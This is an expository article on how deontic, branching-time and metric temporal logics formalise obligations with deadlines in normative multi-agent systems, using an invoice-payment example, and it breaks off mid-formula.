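# Formal representation of obligations with deadlines in normative multi-agent systems

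## What an obligation with a deadline consists of

A normative multi-agent system is a set of interacting agents under explicit norms that they can break. The agents may be any mix of people, firms and computer programs, and the norms specify what each agent must, may or must not do. Many of these norms have a time limit. For example, a tenant must pay the rent by the end of the month, and a customer has 30 days to pay an invoice. Researchers who build these systems want to write such norms precisely enough for a program to work out who must do what by when, and who has failed to do it. They use deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission), temporal logic (the logic of what holds at which times) and several rule languages for law and business software.

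Deadlines are awkward to formalise because an agent usually misses one by doing nothing. Breaking a prohibition involves an act that can be logged, whereas a missed deadline may leave no log entry. The system must still detect the breach at a definite moment.

### Norms that agents can break

Meyer and Wieringa complained in 1993 that designers of computer systems often just rule out illegal behaviour, and so never specify what should happen when it occurs anyway. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) quotes that complaint and argues that agents in normative multi-agent systems decide for themselves whether to follow a norm, so norms are soft constraints and the system has to deal with agents that do not comply. A 2007 workshop worked on a fuller definition of a normative multi-agent system. According to *Introduction to the special issue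 on normative multiagent systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2008), the new definition also requires mechanisms that detect when agents violate or fulfil norms.

A railway company can build a barrier that keeps people without tickets off the platform, or leave the platform open and fine people who travel without a ticket. In *Governing Governance*, a doctoral thesis on the formal analysis of institutions, King (2016) calls the barrier regimentation and the fine enforcement. He has reservations about regimentation because designers cannot always control the agents directly, and because an agent sometimes ought to break the norm, like a driver who exceeds the speed limit in an emergency.

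A hard deadline in scheduling is a barrier that rules out any schedule that misses it. An engineer scheduling the tasks of a braking controller discards any order in which a task finishes late, and so has no reason to describe what would be owed if a task were late. With a supplier's payment term, however, the system has to represent the late case. If a customer pays late, on day 40, then reminders, interest and the supplier's right to stop deliveries may all depend on that lateness.

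### The parts of the obligation

*Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues, 2007) opens with the example "Customers must pay within 30 days, after receiving the invoice". This obligation has a bearer (the customer), a trigger (receipt of the invoice), a content (payment) and a deadline (the end of day 30). A complete account also needs the consequence of failure, which the example does not specify. This may be a fine or only the fact that the customer is now in breach.

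Formalisms differ in which of these parts they represent explicitly. In *A Real-Time Semantics for Norms with Deadlines*, Hindriks and van Riemsdijk (2013) represent a norm as a triple (*c*, φ, *ttf*). If condition *c* holds now, it becomes obligatory to achieve φ before the "time-to-fulfill" *ttf* has run out. The invoice norm becomes (invoice received, payment made, 30), with the deadline falling 30 days after the trigger holds. A *ttf* of zero is also allowed, and suits a hotel employee who must have the entrance unlocked the moment a client stands at it. The triple has no separate element for the bearer, who is named only inside the conditions, or for a penalty.

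In *Meeting the Deadline*, Dignum, Broersen and colleagues attach the agent's name to the obligation itself. The reason is clear from an example in which someone promises to write the introduction to a paper but does not, and a co-author writes it instead. Whether the first author has met the obligation depends on whether its content was "there is an introduction" or "this person sees to it that there is one". The impersonal content is enough for the running example, since suppliers seldom mind who pays an invoice.

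A deadline can be any proposition or event whose occurrence marks the limit, called a deadline condition. For example, a seller must hand over the receipt before the buyer leaves the store. In an example from Governatori and colleagues, I must finish work before dinner, but I do not know exactly when dinner will be. A clock time is the special case in which everyone can tell beforehand when the condition will occur.

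The sentence "customers must pay within 30 days" is a standing norm. It stays in force for as long as the supplier trades on those terms, and it creates a new obligation each time an invoice arrives. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk call this a detached obligation, and only a detached obligation can be overdue. If a customer receives invoices on day 0 and day 10, the two obligations are due by day 30 and day 40, and the customer may meet one and miss the other. Logicians call the inference from norm to obligation factual detachment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* states it as follows: from *p*, and "if *p*, then it ought to be that *q*", conclude that it ought to be that *q*. Critics of the principle point to conditionals triggered by a wrong, such as "if Doe does kill his mother, he must kill her gently". The inference is unproblematic for norms like the payment norm,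 because receiving an invoice is not a wrong.

Obligations also differ in when their content must be true. Paying within 30 days is an achievement obligation, which means its content must become true at least once before the deadline. A maintenance obligation's content must be true at every moment while the obligation is in force. Governatori and colleagues give the example of a bank whose customers must keep a positive balance for 30 days after opening an account. Most prohibitions are maintenance obligations, because forbidding a state means requiring its absence throughout.

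The end of day 30 has opposite effects in these two examples. It releases the account holder, who can breach the obligation only before then, when the balance is not positive. If the account is overdrawn from day 20 to day 30, the violation dates from day 20, and the bank's records prove it. The customer with the invoice cannot be in breach on or before day 30, even if they have done nothing about paying, but is in breach once day 30 has passed without payment.

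### Traces, futures and the violation constant

Stating any of this formally requires a model of time. A trace records one run of a system as a sequence of states or events, with times where these matter. Linear-time logics evaluate a formula on one such sequence. Governatori and colleagues take this approach, using a finite sequence of discrete instants that can represent days. In branching time, a state may have several possible successors, so the future forms a tree, and formulas can describe what happens on every path or on at least one. Dignum and colleagues use CTL (computation tree logic), the best-known branching-time logic.

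Both pictures are useful. On day 0 the customer may still pay or not pay, and a designer checking whether the norm works as intended will ask whether every future in which the time runs out without payment contains a violation at that point. A program that monitors an actual customer has only one trace, which grows daily.

The violation itself also needs a symbol. The usual device is a violation constant, a special proposition Viol(*a*) that is true in the states where agent *a* has broken a norm. It descends from a proposal that the logician Alan Ross Anderson published in the 1950s. Anderson wanted to do without a primitive notion of obligation, and defined it through necessity and a constant *s*:

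O*p* = □(¬*p* → *s*)

In words, *p* is obligatory if, necessarily, *s* holds whenever *p* is false. He added the axiom ¬□*s*, that *s* is not necessary. Without this axiom, *s* could be necessary, and then the implication would hold for any *p* and everything would be obligatory.

Anderson first read *s* as something like "the sanction has been invoked" or "there is a liability to sanction". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also considers the plainer reading, "some normative demand has been violated", but notes that it looks circular as an analysis of obligation, since a normative demand is itself an obligation. This objection matters to a philosopher who wants to know what obligation is, but much less to an engineer who takes the norms as given and needs a marker for breaches. The plainer reading also fits deadlines better, because customers often miss them without anyone imposing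 a sanction.

A proof can even establish what the constant means. Lokhorst (2006), in *Andersonian Deontic Logic, Propositional Quantification, and Mally*, studies systems with the positive counterpart of *s*, a constant *e* that Anderson called "the good thing". Other logicians had glossed it as "what morality requires", "the law", or "it is not the case that all hell breaks loose", and Lokhorst remarks that most of this sounds like poetry. He adds quantifiers over propositions and proves, for a wide range of these systems, that *e* is equivalent to ∀*p*(O*p* → *p*), meaning that whatever is obligatory is true. So *e* means that all obligations are fulfilled, and its negation means that at least one is not.

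That result is exact, but Anderson's scheme does not extend to deadlines. If *p* is "the customer has paid", then *p* is false on day 5 of a 30-day payment period. In Anderson's underlying logic, whatever is necessary is also true, so *s* follows at once and the customer is in breach 25 days early. "Not fulfilled" and "violated" coincide in a logic without time, but this obligation can go unfulfilled for up to 30 days without anyone having done wrong. The antecedent therefore has to include the deadline, so that Viol(*a*) holds if the deadline has come and the agent has not achieved the content by then.

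A bare Viol(*a*) also records that the agent is in breach without identifying which obligation was breached, a weakness that Dignum and colleagues acknowledge. A tenant who owes rent every month, for example, has a different obligation each month. Dignum and colleagues consider giving every obligation its own identifier, but find that this would hide conflicts between norms, such as when a budget cut forbids a researcher to pay a conference fee that the researcher already owes. Governatori and colleagues use a label and a date, so viol(inv) at day 31 marks a breach of the invoice rules on that day.

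### Why an achievement obligation needs a deadline

Suppose a norm requires a seller to give a receipt to a buyer who has paid, but sets no deadline. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk argue that such a norm is too weak to regulate anything. If the buyer still has no receipt after a week, or even a year, the seller can answer that it will come, and no record of the seller's conduct, however long, can prove this false.

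Program verification distinguishes safety properties from liveness properties. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. If a run violates it, some finite part of the run already shows the violation, and nothing that happens later can undo it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Any finite part of a run can be continued in a way that satisfies it, so only an infinite run can violate it, and no one can inspect a complete infinite run. "The seller gives a receipt at some time" is a liveness property, but adding a deadline, as in "The seller gives a receipt within one day", makes it a safety property, because a record that covers the day and contains no receipt shows a violation. Achievement obligations therefore need deadlines, while maintenance obligations, such as keeping a positive balance, are safety properties with or without an end date.

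The gain depends on the deadline arriving. Dignum and colleagues ask what happens to an obligation if its deadline condition never occurs. On one reading, the obligation is void because no one ever evaluates compliance. On another, the agent must still comply at some point, but that point can be arbitrarily far in the future, so the seller can use the same excuse again. A deadline set as a clock time avoids this problem if the model makes time advance past every point.

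Suppose an invoice arrives on day 0 and is payable within 30 days. In trace A the customer pays on day 20, in trace B nobody ever does anything, and in trace C the customer pays on day 40.

| Trace | Recorded events | Status on day 19 | Status on day 25 | Status on day 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | invoice day 0, payment day 20 | pending | met | met |
| B | invoice day 0 | pending | pending | violated |
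| C | invoice day 0, payment day 40 | pending | pending | violated |

The three traces are identical up to day 19, so a program that processes them as they grow must give the same verdict on each until then. B and C stay identical up to day 39, so whatever puts the customer in breach on day 31 in C must also be present in B. A program that waits for a payment and compares its date with the due date could still detect the breach in C, but not in B, which contains no payment.

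Dating the violation to day 31 is partly a convention. Governatori and colleagues let the customer pay on day 30 itself, so the obligation can first be violated the next day, whereas their general template places the violation at the instant the deadline condition occurs. The grounds for the violation are harder to identify. Their rule for the invoice has two premises, that the invoice arrived and that the obligation to pay is still in force 31 days later. Neither premise mentions non-payment, but the second presupposes it, because payment would have ended the obligation. Trace B has no entry for non-payment or for the arrival of day 31. This leaves open at which instant the violation in trace B holds, and from what a program derives it when no event has occurred.

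## Deadlines as conditions in branching-time deontic logic

In branching-time deontic logic, the definition of obligation settles both questions. If the customer in trace B is under the obligation on day 0, the violation holds in the first state where the deadline condition is true, because "the customer has paid" has been false in every state up to then. No event has to occur at that moment.

The definition grew out of dynamic deontic logic, a logic of actions. Dynamic logic has a formula [α]φ, meaning that φ holds after every way of performing action α. In 1988 John-Jules Meyer combined dynamic logic with Anderson's violation constant. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (Mellema and Dignum, 2022) dates the use of dynamic and temporal logics as deontic logics from this step. On this approach an action is forbidden if performing it leads to a violation, and obligatory if doing anything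 else leads to one. These definitions don't allow for a deadline. If paying is obligatory on day 0 in this sense, a customer who does anything else that day is already in breach. Anderson's own definition produced the same premature violation.

Dignum and Kuiper (1997), in *Combining dynamic deontic logic and temporal logic for the specification of deadlines*, added temporal logic to dynamic deontic logic. They considered an intelligent agent that constantly monitors an agenda to decide what to do next, and treated the agenda as a set of deontic temporal constraints. In their logic, an obligation can start at a certain time or event and can require the agent to act immediately, as soon as possible, before a deadline, or periodically. The logic assumed discrete time, and Dignum and Kuiper (1998), in *Specifying Deadlines with Continuous Time Using Deontic and Temporal Logic*, found that its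 definitions do not carry over to dense time.

Dignum and colleagues then simplified the approach. They left out explicit actions and clock times, treated the deadline as a proposition δ that is true at some point, and defined the obligation as a CTL formula. Their operator O(ρ ≤ δ) means the agent is obliged to achieve ρ before δ.

### Three readings of "obliged before δ"

The English phrase "The customer is obliged to pay before δ" is ambiguous. It could mean that at some moment before δ the customer will become obliged to pay at once. Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, use a formula of this form for a promise with no fixed date, meaning that at some future time the agent ought to see to it that the promised thing happens. This reading is useless for the invoice norm because the customer could not tell on which day the obligation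 would arise.

The phrase could also mean that an obligation to pay is in force at every moment until δ and requires a payment at each moment. Some debts work like this, as in another of Rong and Ding's examples, where a borrower owes interest every year until the principal is repaid. But if the invoice were read this way, the customer in trace A would be in breach on day 0.

The supplier means that a single obligation is in force from day 0 and that the customer may choose when to meet it, as long as they do so by δ. O(ρ ≤ δ) formalises this reading.

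Rong and Ding suggest repeating the "next time" operator as a shortcut for deadlines at a fixed time. Thirty repetitions in front of an obligation to pay place that obligation on day 30. But the formula creates no duty before day 30, so a customer who pays on day 20 has not yet fulfilled anything. The shortcut suits a payment that must be made on a given day better than one that may be made at any time up to it.

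### The truth condition

Let *s* be a state in a CTL model, and let a path σ = σ₀, σ₁, σ₂, … be one possible future starting from *s*. Then O(ρ ≤ δ) is true at *s* if and only if the following holds for every such path and every *j* ≥ 0:

if δ is true at σⱼ, and ρ is false at σᵢ for all *i* from 0 to *j*, then Viol(*a*) is true at σⱼ.

So whenever the deadline condition holds and the agent has not achieved ρ by then, there is a violation at that point. The same definition fits into a single CTL formula:

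O(ρ ≤ δ) = ¬E(¬ρ U (δ ∧ ¬Viol(*a*)))

Here E means "there is a future in which" and U means "until". The formula rules out any future in which ρ stays false until a state where δ is true and Viol(*a*) is false. Since the operator abbreviates a CTL formula, an existing CTL model checker can evaluate it without special machinery for norms.

The "until" in this formula is not the usual one. Rong and Ding give the usual definition: φ until ψ holds if ψ is true at some time *t*, now or later, and φ is true at every moment from now until just before *t*. The formula above needs φ to be true at *t* as well. Dignum and colleagues write the usual version as Uᵉ, with *e* marking that it excludes the final state, and define the inclusive version from it: φ U ψ is φ Uᵉ (φ ∧ ψ). With the usual until, the obligation therefore becomes

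O(ρ ≤ δ) = ¬E(¬ρ Uᵉ (¬ρ ∧ δ ∧ ¬Viol(*a*)))

with an extra ¬ρ at the end. Anyone who copies the shorter formula into a tool with the usual until gets a stricter norm, under which a payment that arrives in the very state where δ becomes true is too late.

That choice affects where a modeller should put the deadline. Suppose each state shows how things stand at the end of a day, so that *s*₃₀ is the end of day 30. With the inclusive until, δ should be true at *s*₃₀, and a payment made on day 30 counts as on time. With the exclusive until, δ should be true at *s*₃₁, which also dates the violation to day 31, as in the defeasible-logic treatment by Governatori and colleagues. Mixing these pairings moves the due date by a day. For example, the inclusive until with δ at *s*₃₁ gives the customer an extra day.

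### Trace B, state by state

Take the inclusive version, with ρ as "the customer has paid" and δ true only at the close of day 30. Suppose O(ρ ≤ δ) is true at *s*₀, when the invoice has arrived. In trace B the truth condition has these effects:

| State | ρ | δ | ρ false in every state so far | Required of Viol(*a*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s*₀ to *s*₂₉ | false | false | yes | nothing |
| *s*₃₀ | false | true | yes | must be true |
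| *s*₃₁ onwards | false | false | yes | nothing |

The "if" part of the condition is false in the first thirty states because δ is false, so the customer can leave the invoice unpaid without a violation. At *s*₃₀ both halves of the "if" part are true for the first time, so Viol(*a*) must hold there.

The derivation uses the norm, the arrival of δ, and the falsity of ρ up to that point. A designer can write the norm as an axiom that in every state, if an invoice arrives, then O(ρ ≤ δ). The CTL model supplies the other two facts, because it assigns every proposition a truth value in every state. Trace B has no entry for non-payment, but "the customer has paid" is still false at *s*₀, *s*₁ and so on. A program that has only an event log needs some reason to infer from a missing payment record that the customer has not paid.

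In trace A, ρ is true from *s*₂₀ onwards. The condition therefore requires nothing at *s*₃₀, since it applies only if ρ has been false until then. Trace C is identical to trace B until *s*₃₉, and its violation is also at *s*₃₀. The customer pays on day 40, ten days after the violation, and no later state can change that violation.

If δ stays true once it becomes true, as "at least 30 days have passed" does, the condition applies again at every later state until ρ holds. Trace C then contains a violation in each state from *s*₃₀ to *s*₃₉, and trace B in every state from *s*₃₀ on. A designer who counts the states where Viol(*a*) is true would get one breach or ten for the same late payment, depending on how the deadline condition was phrased.

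A further difficulty is that invoices arriving on different days have different deadlines, so each needs its own δ. Dignum and colleagues concede that deadlines like "within one week after delivery" need a more powerful language that can refer to time explicitly.

### What the definition implies

One property that follows directly from the truth condition is monotony in ρ: if ρ implies ρ′, then O(ρ ≤ δ) implies O(ρ′ ≤ δ). A path that reaches δ without ρ′ has also reached it without ρ, so O(ρ ≤ δ) already requires a violation there. A customer who must pay by bank transfer by day 30 must therefore pay by day 30. By the same reasoning, a customer who must pay by day 30 must also "pay or tear up the invoice" by then. This is the deadline version of Ross's paradox. It causes few problems here, because a customer who tears up the invoice without paying fulfils only the weaker obligation and still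 incurs a violation on day 30.

The direction is reversed for δ. If δ′ implies δ, then O(ρ ≤ δ) implies O(ρ ≤ δ′), because δ is true in every state where δ′ is true. Someone who must submit accounts before any month ends must submit them before December ends. Whether an obligation to pay by day 30 implies an obligation to pay by day 40 depends on how the modeller writes the deadlines. The inference is valid if they are written as "at least 30 days have passed" and "at least 40 days have passed", because the second condition implies the first. It fails if they are written as "it is the close of day 30" and "it is the close of day 40", because the second does not imply the first.

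Two deadlines for the same content combine into one. O(ρ ≤ δ) and O(ρ ≤ γ) are together equivalent to O(ρ ≤ δ ∨ γ), since δ ∨ γ is true in exactly the states where δ or γ is true. If a customer must pay before the month ends and before closing the account, the effective deadline is whichever comes first.

Achievement obligations with the same deadline do not satisfy agglomeration, the principle, accepted in many deontic logics, that two obligations add up to an obligation to do both together. This is the correct result, since an auditor who must be in the Oslo office at some point before the quarter ends, and in the Rome office at some point before the quarter ends, has no obligation to be in both at once. Suppose the only path from σ₀ has the auditor in Oslo at σ₁ and in Rome at σ₂, with δ true at σ₃ and no violation anywhere. Both separate obligations then hold at σ₀. The combined obligation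 does not, because "in Oslo and in Rome" is never true on the path, so it would require a violation at σ₃. The obligations do combine if both contents stay true once achieved, as "has visited Oslo" and "has visited Rome" do.

The operator also keeps the obligation in force while the agent delays. If O(ρ ≤ δ) is true in a state and ρ is false there, O(ρ ≤ δ) is true in every successor state. The proof takes any path that starts from a successor and adds the present state to the front. If ρ is false along the successor's path up to a δ-state, it is false along the longer path too, and the original obligation already requires a violation at that δ-state. In trace B the customer is therefore still obliged on every day from day 1 up to the deadline, without a separate rule of inertia.

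Dignum and colleagues observe that this operator also persists beyond the deadline. That is formally correct, but the persistence can be vacuous. If δ is true only at the close of day 30, the condition has no δ-state to apply to from day 31 onwards, so O(ρ′ ≤ δ) is true for every ρ′, including ρ. The truth of O(ρ ≤ δ) on day 35 of trace C is therefore no evidence that the customer still owes the money.

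### Deadlines that never come, and deadlines that are already here

An absent deadline can be represented by ⊥, the proposition that is always false. O(ρ ≤ ⊥) is true in every state of every model for any ρ, because a violation requires a state where the deadline condition is true, and no state satisfies ⊥. Every agent is therefore obliged to do everything, but can ignore all of these obligations without committing a violation. Dignum and colleagues compare this with the obligation to make a tautology true, which standard deontic logic accepts and no one can violate. Besides this reading and the one on which the agent must still comply eventually, they mention a third, on which no obligation with such a deadline exists.

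A milder form of the problem arises with ordinary deadline conditions. If a seller must hand over a receipt before the buyer leaves the store, a future in which the buyer never leaves contains no violation, even if the seller never hands one over. Designers of practical norm languages accept this consequence. *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions* (2021) makes the deadline clause optional, although it notes that an obligation without a deadline cannot be violated and so gives no incentive to act.

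The other extreme is ⊤, the proposition that is always true. O(ρ ≤ ⊤) puts the deadline at the present moment. With the inclusive until, it implies that ρ is true now or the agent is in violation now. This is the right result for Hindriks and van Riemsdijk's hotel employee, who has no time to unlock the entrance. With the exclusive until, the violation is unavoidable, even if the door is already open. Dignum and colleagues deliberately choose this harsher result, arguing that an agent needs time to decide and act, and has none if the deadline is now.

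The logic also allows O(⊥ ≤ δ), an obligation to achieve the impossible, which amounts to a guarantee that every δ-state is a violation. Anyone who holds that no one can be obliged to do the impossible has to add an axiom to exclude such obligations.

### Achievement implies obligation

Dignum and colleagues found a more serious fault in their own definition. If an agent will achieve ρ before δ in every possible future, the definition implies that the agent is obliged to achieve it. No future reaches δ without ρ, so the condition holds in every future and O(ρ ≤ δ) is true whether or not any norm exists. In particular, O(ρ ≤ δ) is true in any state where ρ is already true. For example, if a customer is certain to walk past the supplier's office this month, the logic implies that the customer is obliged to do so.

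Anderson's □(¬*p* → *s*) has the same defect, since it is true whenever *p* is necessary. Both definitions describe an obligation only by what happens when the agent fails, so they hold trivially when the agent cannot fail.

The spurious obligations don't affect a program that only looks for violations, because they are exactly the obligations that the agent is certain to fulfil. But a program that lists what a customer owes will include them, and a norm that applies whenever someone has an obligation will be triggered by them.

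Dignum and colleagues suggest that the definition lacks the causal link between failure and violation, since it guarantees a violation when the agent fails but also allows one when the agent does not. Their stronger operator therefore requires that, in every future, the deadline condition occurs and no violation precedes its first occurrence. In each future, if the agent brings about ρ in time, no violation may ever follow; otherwise, the violation must hold permanently from the deadline.

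This removes many of the spurious obligations, but not all, because the operator distinguishes failure from success only if failure is possible. A customer who is certain to walk past the office before the month ends, and who never breaks any norm in any future, is again obliged to walk past it. All the requirements are met, since the month will end, the customer walks past in time, and no violation comes before or after.

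It also rules out real obligations. Suppose the customer pays the invoice on day 20 but, in some possible future, misses a rent payment on day 60. The requirement that no violation may follow timely performance then fails, since Viol(*a*) does not distinguish the rent from the invoice. By the definition, the customer therefore had no obligation on day 0 to pay the invoice. Mellema and Dignum identify this defect in explaining why the definition cannot handle repeated obligations such as rent.

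### Success constants

The same four logicians also suggested specifying success as well as failure. For this they used a second constant, Idl(*a*), which marks states where agent *a* has done what a norm required, in the same way that Viol(*a*) marks breaches. An obligation then has to guarantee Viol(*a*) at a missed deadline and Idl(*a*) at a timely achievement. One way to write the addition, with the usual until, is

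¬E((¬ρ ∧ ¬δ) Uᵉ (ρ ∧ ¬Idl(*a*)))

It rules out any future in which the agent first achieves ρ at a moment when Idl(*a*) is false and δ has not occurred earlier. The customer who is certain to walk past the office no longer has an obligation to do so, provided that Idl(*a*) is false when the customer walks past. In the invoice example, the supplier's norm makes Idl(*a*) true at *s*₂₀ in trace A, and the obligation holds, as it should.

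Idl(*a*) has to be independent of Viol(*a*) for this to work. If it were only the negation of Viol(*a*), any agent not in violation would satisfy the new clause whatever it did, and the original problem would recur.

The repair is incomplete even with an independent constant. In a state where ρ and Idl(*a*) are both true, the violation clause is satisfied because ρ is already true, and the success clause is satisfied because ρ is first achieved now, when Idl(*a*) is true. So ρ ∧ Idl(*a*) still implies O(ρ ≤ δ) for every δ. For example, if the customer pays the rent at the moment it starts to rain, Idl(*a*) is true because of the rent, and the definition implies that the customer was obliged to make it rain. The success clause could instead require Idl(*a*) in every state up to the deadline where ρ is true, not just the first. That blocks some of these cases, but "the customer has paid" stays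 true after payment, so Idl(*a*) would also have to stay true from day 20 to day 30.

Breaches of other norms can also create unwanted obligations. Suppose the customer has an overdue tax return, which makes Viol(*a*) true at the close of day 30 in every future. Under the original definition, each state where δ holds is then already a violation, so O(ρ ≤ δ) is true for every ρ. The customer is obliged to pay the invoice, repaint the supplier's office and walk on the moon, all by day 30. The success clause eliminates the obligation to repaint if there is some future in which the customer repaints the office in time and Idl(*a*) is false at that point. It does not eliminate the obligation to walk on the moon, because the customer does not get there by day 30 in any future. The success clause therefore has nothing to apply to, while the overdue tax return satisfies the violation clause.

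### Indexing violations by norm

Most of these errors arise because all of an agent's norms share one constant. Suppose every norm *n* has its own constants Viol(*a*, *n*) and Idl(*a*, *n*), and its own operator Oₙ(ρ ≤ δ) that refers only to them. The overdue tax return then makes Viol(*a*, tax) true but not Viol(*a*, invoice), so it creates no obligations under the invoice norm. Paying the rent in the rain no longer creates an obligation under that norm either. With the causal operator, a missed rent payment on day 60 no longer cancels an invoice obligation that the customer met on day 20.

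Indexing does not help with the violation-only definition when ρ is certain, because that problem does not depend on the value of any violation constant. If the customer walks past the office in every future, Oₙ(ρ ≤ δ) is true for every norm *n*. Indexing also does not separate different contents under the same norm. If it is raining when the customer pays the invoice, ρ ∧ Idl(*a*, invoice) is true with ρ as "it is raining", so the invoice norm requires rain.

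To exclude such cases, the index must include the content and the deadline as well as the norm. Dignum and colleagues consider giving each violation the same parameters as its obligation. Unlike arbitrary identifiers, these would also keep related violations comparable. A violation would then be a modal operator rather than a simple proposition, and one would have to decide on its logic, including whether a violation with deadline δ is also a violation with deadline δ′ whenever δ′ implies δ. They left this for separate work.

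### Obligations to act

The accounts so far treat the content of an obligation as a condition. Robert Demolombe's account of obligations with deadlines stays within dynamic deontic logic, where the content is an action. The obligation is then for the customer to pay, rather than for the invoice to have been paid.

This fits the way people usually describe duties, and it makes clear who has to act. It also changes how a model must represent trace B. In dynamic logic, a system moves from one state to the next when agents perform actions, so omitting a required action means performing a different one. The logic can detect thirty days of inactivity only if the model fills them with steps such as waiting, each of which counts as not paying. CTL also needs these steps, but it doesn't need a description of what the customer does in them.

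King's background survey includes a three-place dynamic-logic operator, O(α < ρ < δ), with a condition on each side of the content ρ. Two-sided limits are common in practice. For example, an employer who must pay salaries between the 25th and the end of the month does not comply by paying on the 10th. The operator O(ρ ≤ δ) can express the lower limit only if the modeller builds it into ρ, for instance as "the employer pays and it is the 25th or later".

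Dignum and colleagues take a middle course with an operator from stit ("seeing to it that") logic, E_*a*ρ, which means that agent *a* sees to it that ρ. Most such logics make ρ true in the same state as E_*a*ρ, but in theirs the action takes one time step, so ρ becomes true in the next state. They replace ¬ρ with ¬E_*a*ρ in the truth condition and use the exclusive until. A customer who sees to the payment in the state just before the deadline is on time, because the payment is complete when δ arrives. If a relative pays the invoice on the customer's behalf, the obligation is met under the impersonal O(ρ ≤ δ) but violated under the stit version. Obligations that the agent must fulfil personally, such as serving a prison sentence or taking an exam, need the stit version.

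### An operator that requires the deadline to arrive

Mellema and Dignum returned to the problem in 2022 because they wanted norms for social simulations, in which agents react to each other's breaches and the same norm applies repeatedly. They carry out the proposal to turn violations into modal operators. Each violation in their logic records the agent, the norm, the content, the time from which it counted and the time at which it occurred. One operator covers violations by acting, such as dropping litter, and another covers violations by omission.

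At a deadline, the omission operator compares the number of deadlines that have passed since the obligation began with the number of times the agent has performed the required action or has already been held in violation. An agent who has performed only once by the second deadline, with no earlier violation, is in breach, but one who performed twice before the first deadline is not. A tenant can therefore pay two months' rent in advance without being in breach at the second deadline, which is difficult to express with a single proposition "the tenant has paid".

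Their obligation operator, which they write with < instead of ≤, is close to the causal operator. It is true for an agent if, in every future, δ occurs at some later point, the norm produces no new violation before δ, and a violation occurs at δ if the agent has not performed by then. O(ρ < ⊥), whose deadline never comes, is therefore always false instead of vacuously true. But because δ must occur in every future, the seller has no obligation to hand over the receipt if the model contains even one future in which the buyer never leaves the store. A modeller has to exclude such futures to get sensible results, which is easy when the deadline is the close of day 30 and harder when it is the buyer's departure.

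A drawback of the ban on new violations, which Mellema and Dignum point out themselves, is that an agent cannot have two obligations under the same norm with different deadlines at the same time. For example, a tenant is not obliged to pay the rent for June until the tenant has paid for May or the May deadline has passed. In the futures where the tenant misses the May deadline, a new violation occurs before the June deadline, which is enough to make the June obligation false now.

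They describe the result as a framework for obligations that are currently "relevant". This may be adequate for rent, but it is a poor fit for a customer who receives one invoice on day 0 and another on day 10. Until the customer has paid the first or missed its deadline on day 30, the second creates no obligation in the logic, although the supplier could already sell that debt or enter it in the accounts. A modeller can avoid the problem by giving each invoice its own norm label, but then the standing norm "customers must pay within 30 days" becomes a separate norm for every invoice. The operator O(ρ ≤ δ) avoids the problem because it never requires the absence of a violation. With δ₁ for day 30 and δ₂ for day 40, both obligations can be true on day 10.

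The 2022 operator also loses monotonicity, so an obligation to deliver the goods and the manual by Friday does not imply an obligation to deliver the goods by Friday. Mellema and Dignum regret this, since they wanted to split obligations into their parts. The operator also does not fully avoid the original fault. If the deadline is certain, the norm produces no violations and the agent performs in every future, then the last requirement is vacuously true and the agent is obliged to do what it was going to do anyway. Mellema and Dignum acknowledge that their use of "if … then" brings in the traditional problems of material implication, and that temporal logic does not express causation naturally.

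The simple operator is enough to derive the violation in trace B. It also reduces to CTL, whose model-checking problem is well understood, whereas Mellema and Dignum leave open whether their richer logic is decidable. Its false positives are obligations that no one can breach or that another norm's violation has already masked, and indexing by norm removes the second kind. However, the simple operator cannot measure the 30 days. The modeller decides in which state δ is true, and nothing in O(ρ ≤ δ) connects that state to the day the invoice arrived. If every step takes the same amount of time, Mellema and Dignum's language can make that connection, because its formulas can store the current time in a variable and compare later times with it.

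## Deadlines as clock times in metric temporal logic and timed state sequences

Metric temporal logic (MTL) includes the 30 days in the formula by attaching a time interval to each temporal operator. Koymans introduced it in 1990 for specifying real-time systems. *Timed Temporal Logics* (Bouyer, Laroussinie and colleagues, 2017) gives the typical requirement that a repair must follow every problem within five minutes. MTL is a linear-time logic, so each formula is true or false of a single trace, whose steps may differ in length.

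### The invoice norm as a formula

MTL adds a timed until to the usual "not" and "and". The formula φ U[*l*,*u*] ψ is true at time *t* if ψ is true at some time *t*′ between *t* + *l* and *t* + *u*, and φ is true at every moment from *t* until just before *t*′. Two abbreviations are enough for most deadlines. F[*l*,*u*] ψ means that ψ is true at some time between *l* and *u* from now, and G[*l*,*u*] ψ means that ψ is true throughout that period. Without an interval, F and G cover the whole future. With time measured in days, the invoice norm becomes

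G(invoice → F[0,30] pay)

In words, whenever an invoice arrives, a payment follows within 30 days. Here "invoice" and "pay" stand for events, so each is true only at the moment its event happens.

The definition above counts the present as part of the future. *Some Recent Results in Metric Temporal Logic* (Ouaknine and Worrell, 2008) uses the common alternative, in which until refers only to later moments. Under that definition, G evaluated on day 0 skips the invoice that arrives on day 0, and traces B and C satisfy the norm. Anyone who copies the formula into a tool should check which definition the tool uses.

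The interval removes two difficulties of the branching-time operator O(ρ ≤ δ). Each invoice starts its own 30-day period, so the modeller needs no separate deadline condition for each one. The modeller can also easily add a lower limit. For example, if an employer must pay salaries between the 25th and the end of a 30-day month, the formula F[24,30] pay must hold at the start of the month.

But the formula doesn't match payments to invoices. If invoices arrive on day 0 and day 10, a single payment on day 20 makes both implications true. The modeller has to give each invoice its own payment proposition, or quantify over invoice numbers in a first-order extension of MTL. The formula also contains no obligation and no violation constant. It only describes the traces in which customers pay on time. *Timed Dyadic Deontic Logic* (2021) keeps explicit obligations and permissions and attaches time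 intervals to them.

### Finding the instant of violation

The formula is true of trace A and false of traces B and C. These verdicts are right, but each applies to a whole trace. In B and C, the implication fails only on day 0, when the invoice arrives and no payment follows within 30 days, even though the customer has done nothing wrong on that day.

Evaluating F[0,30] pay on other days does not show when the breach occurs either. In trace C, the formula is false before day 10 and true from day 10 to day 40, when the payment is at most 30 days away. It is therefore true on day 31, when the customer is in breach.

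Some versions of MTL also have operators for the past, and these can date the violation. The formula φ S[*l*,*u*] ψ, read "φ since ψ", is true now if ψ was true at some moment between *l* and *u* ago and φ has been true at every moment after that, up to and including now. The condition for a missed deadline is then

¬pay S[30,30] invoice

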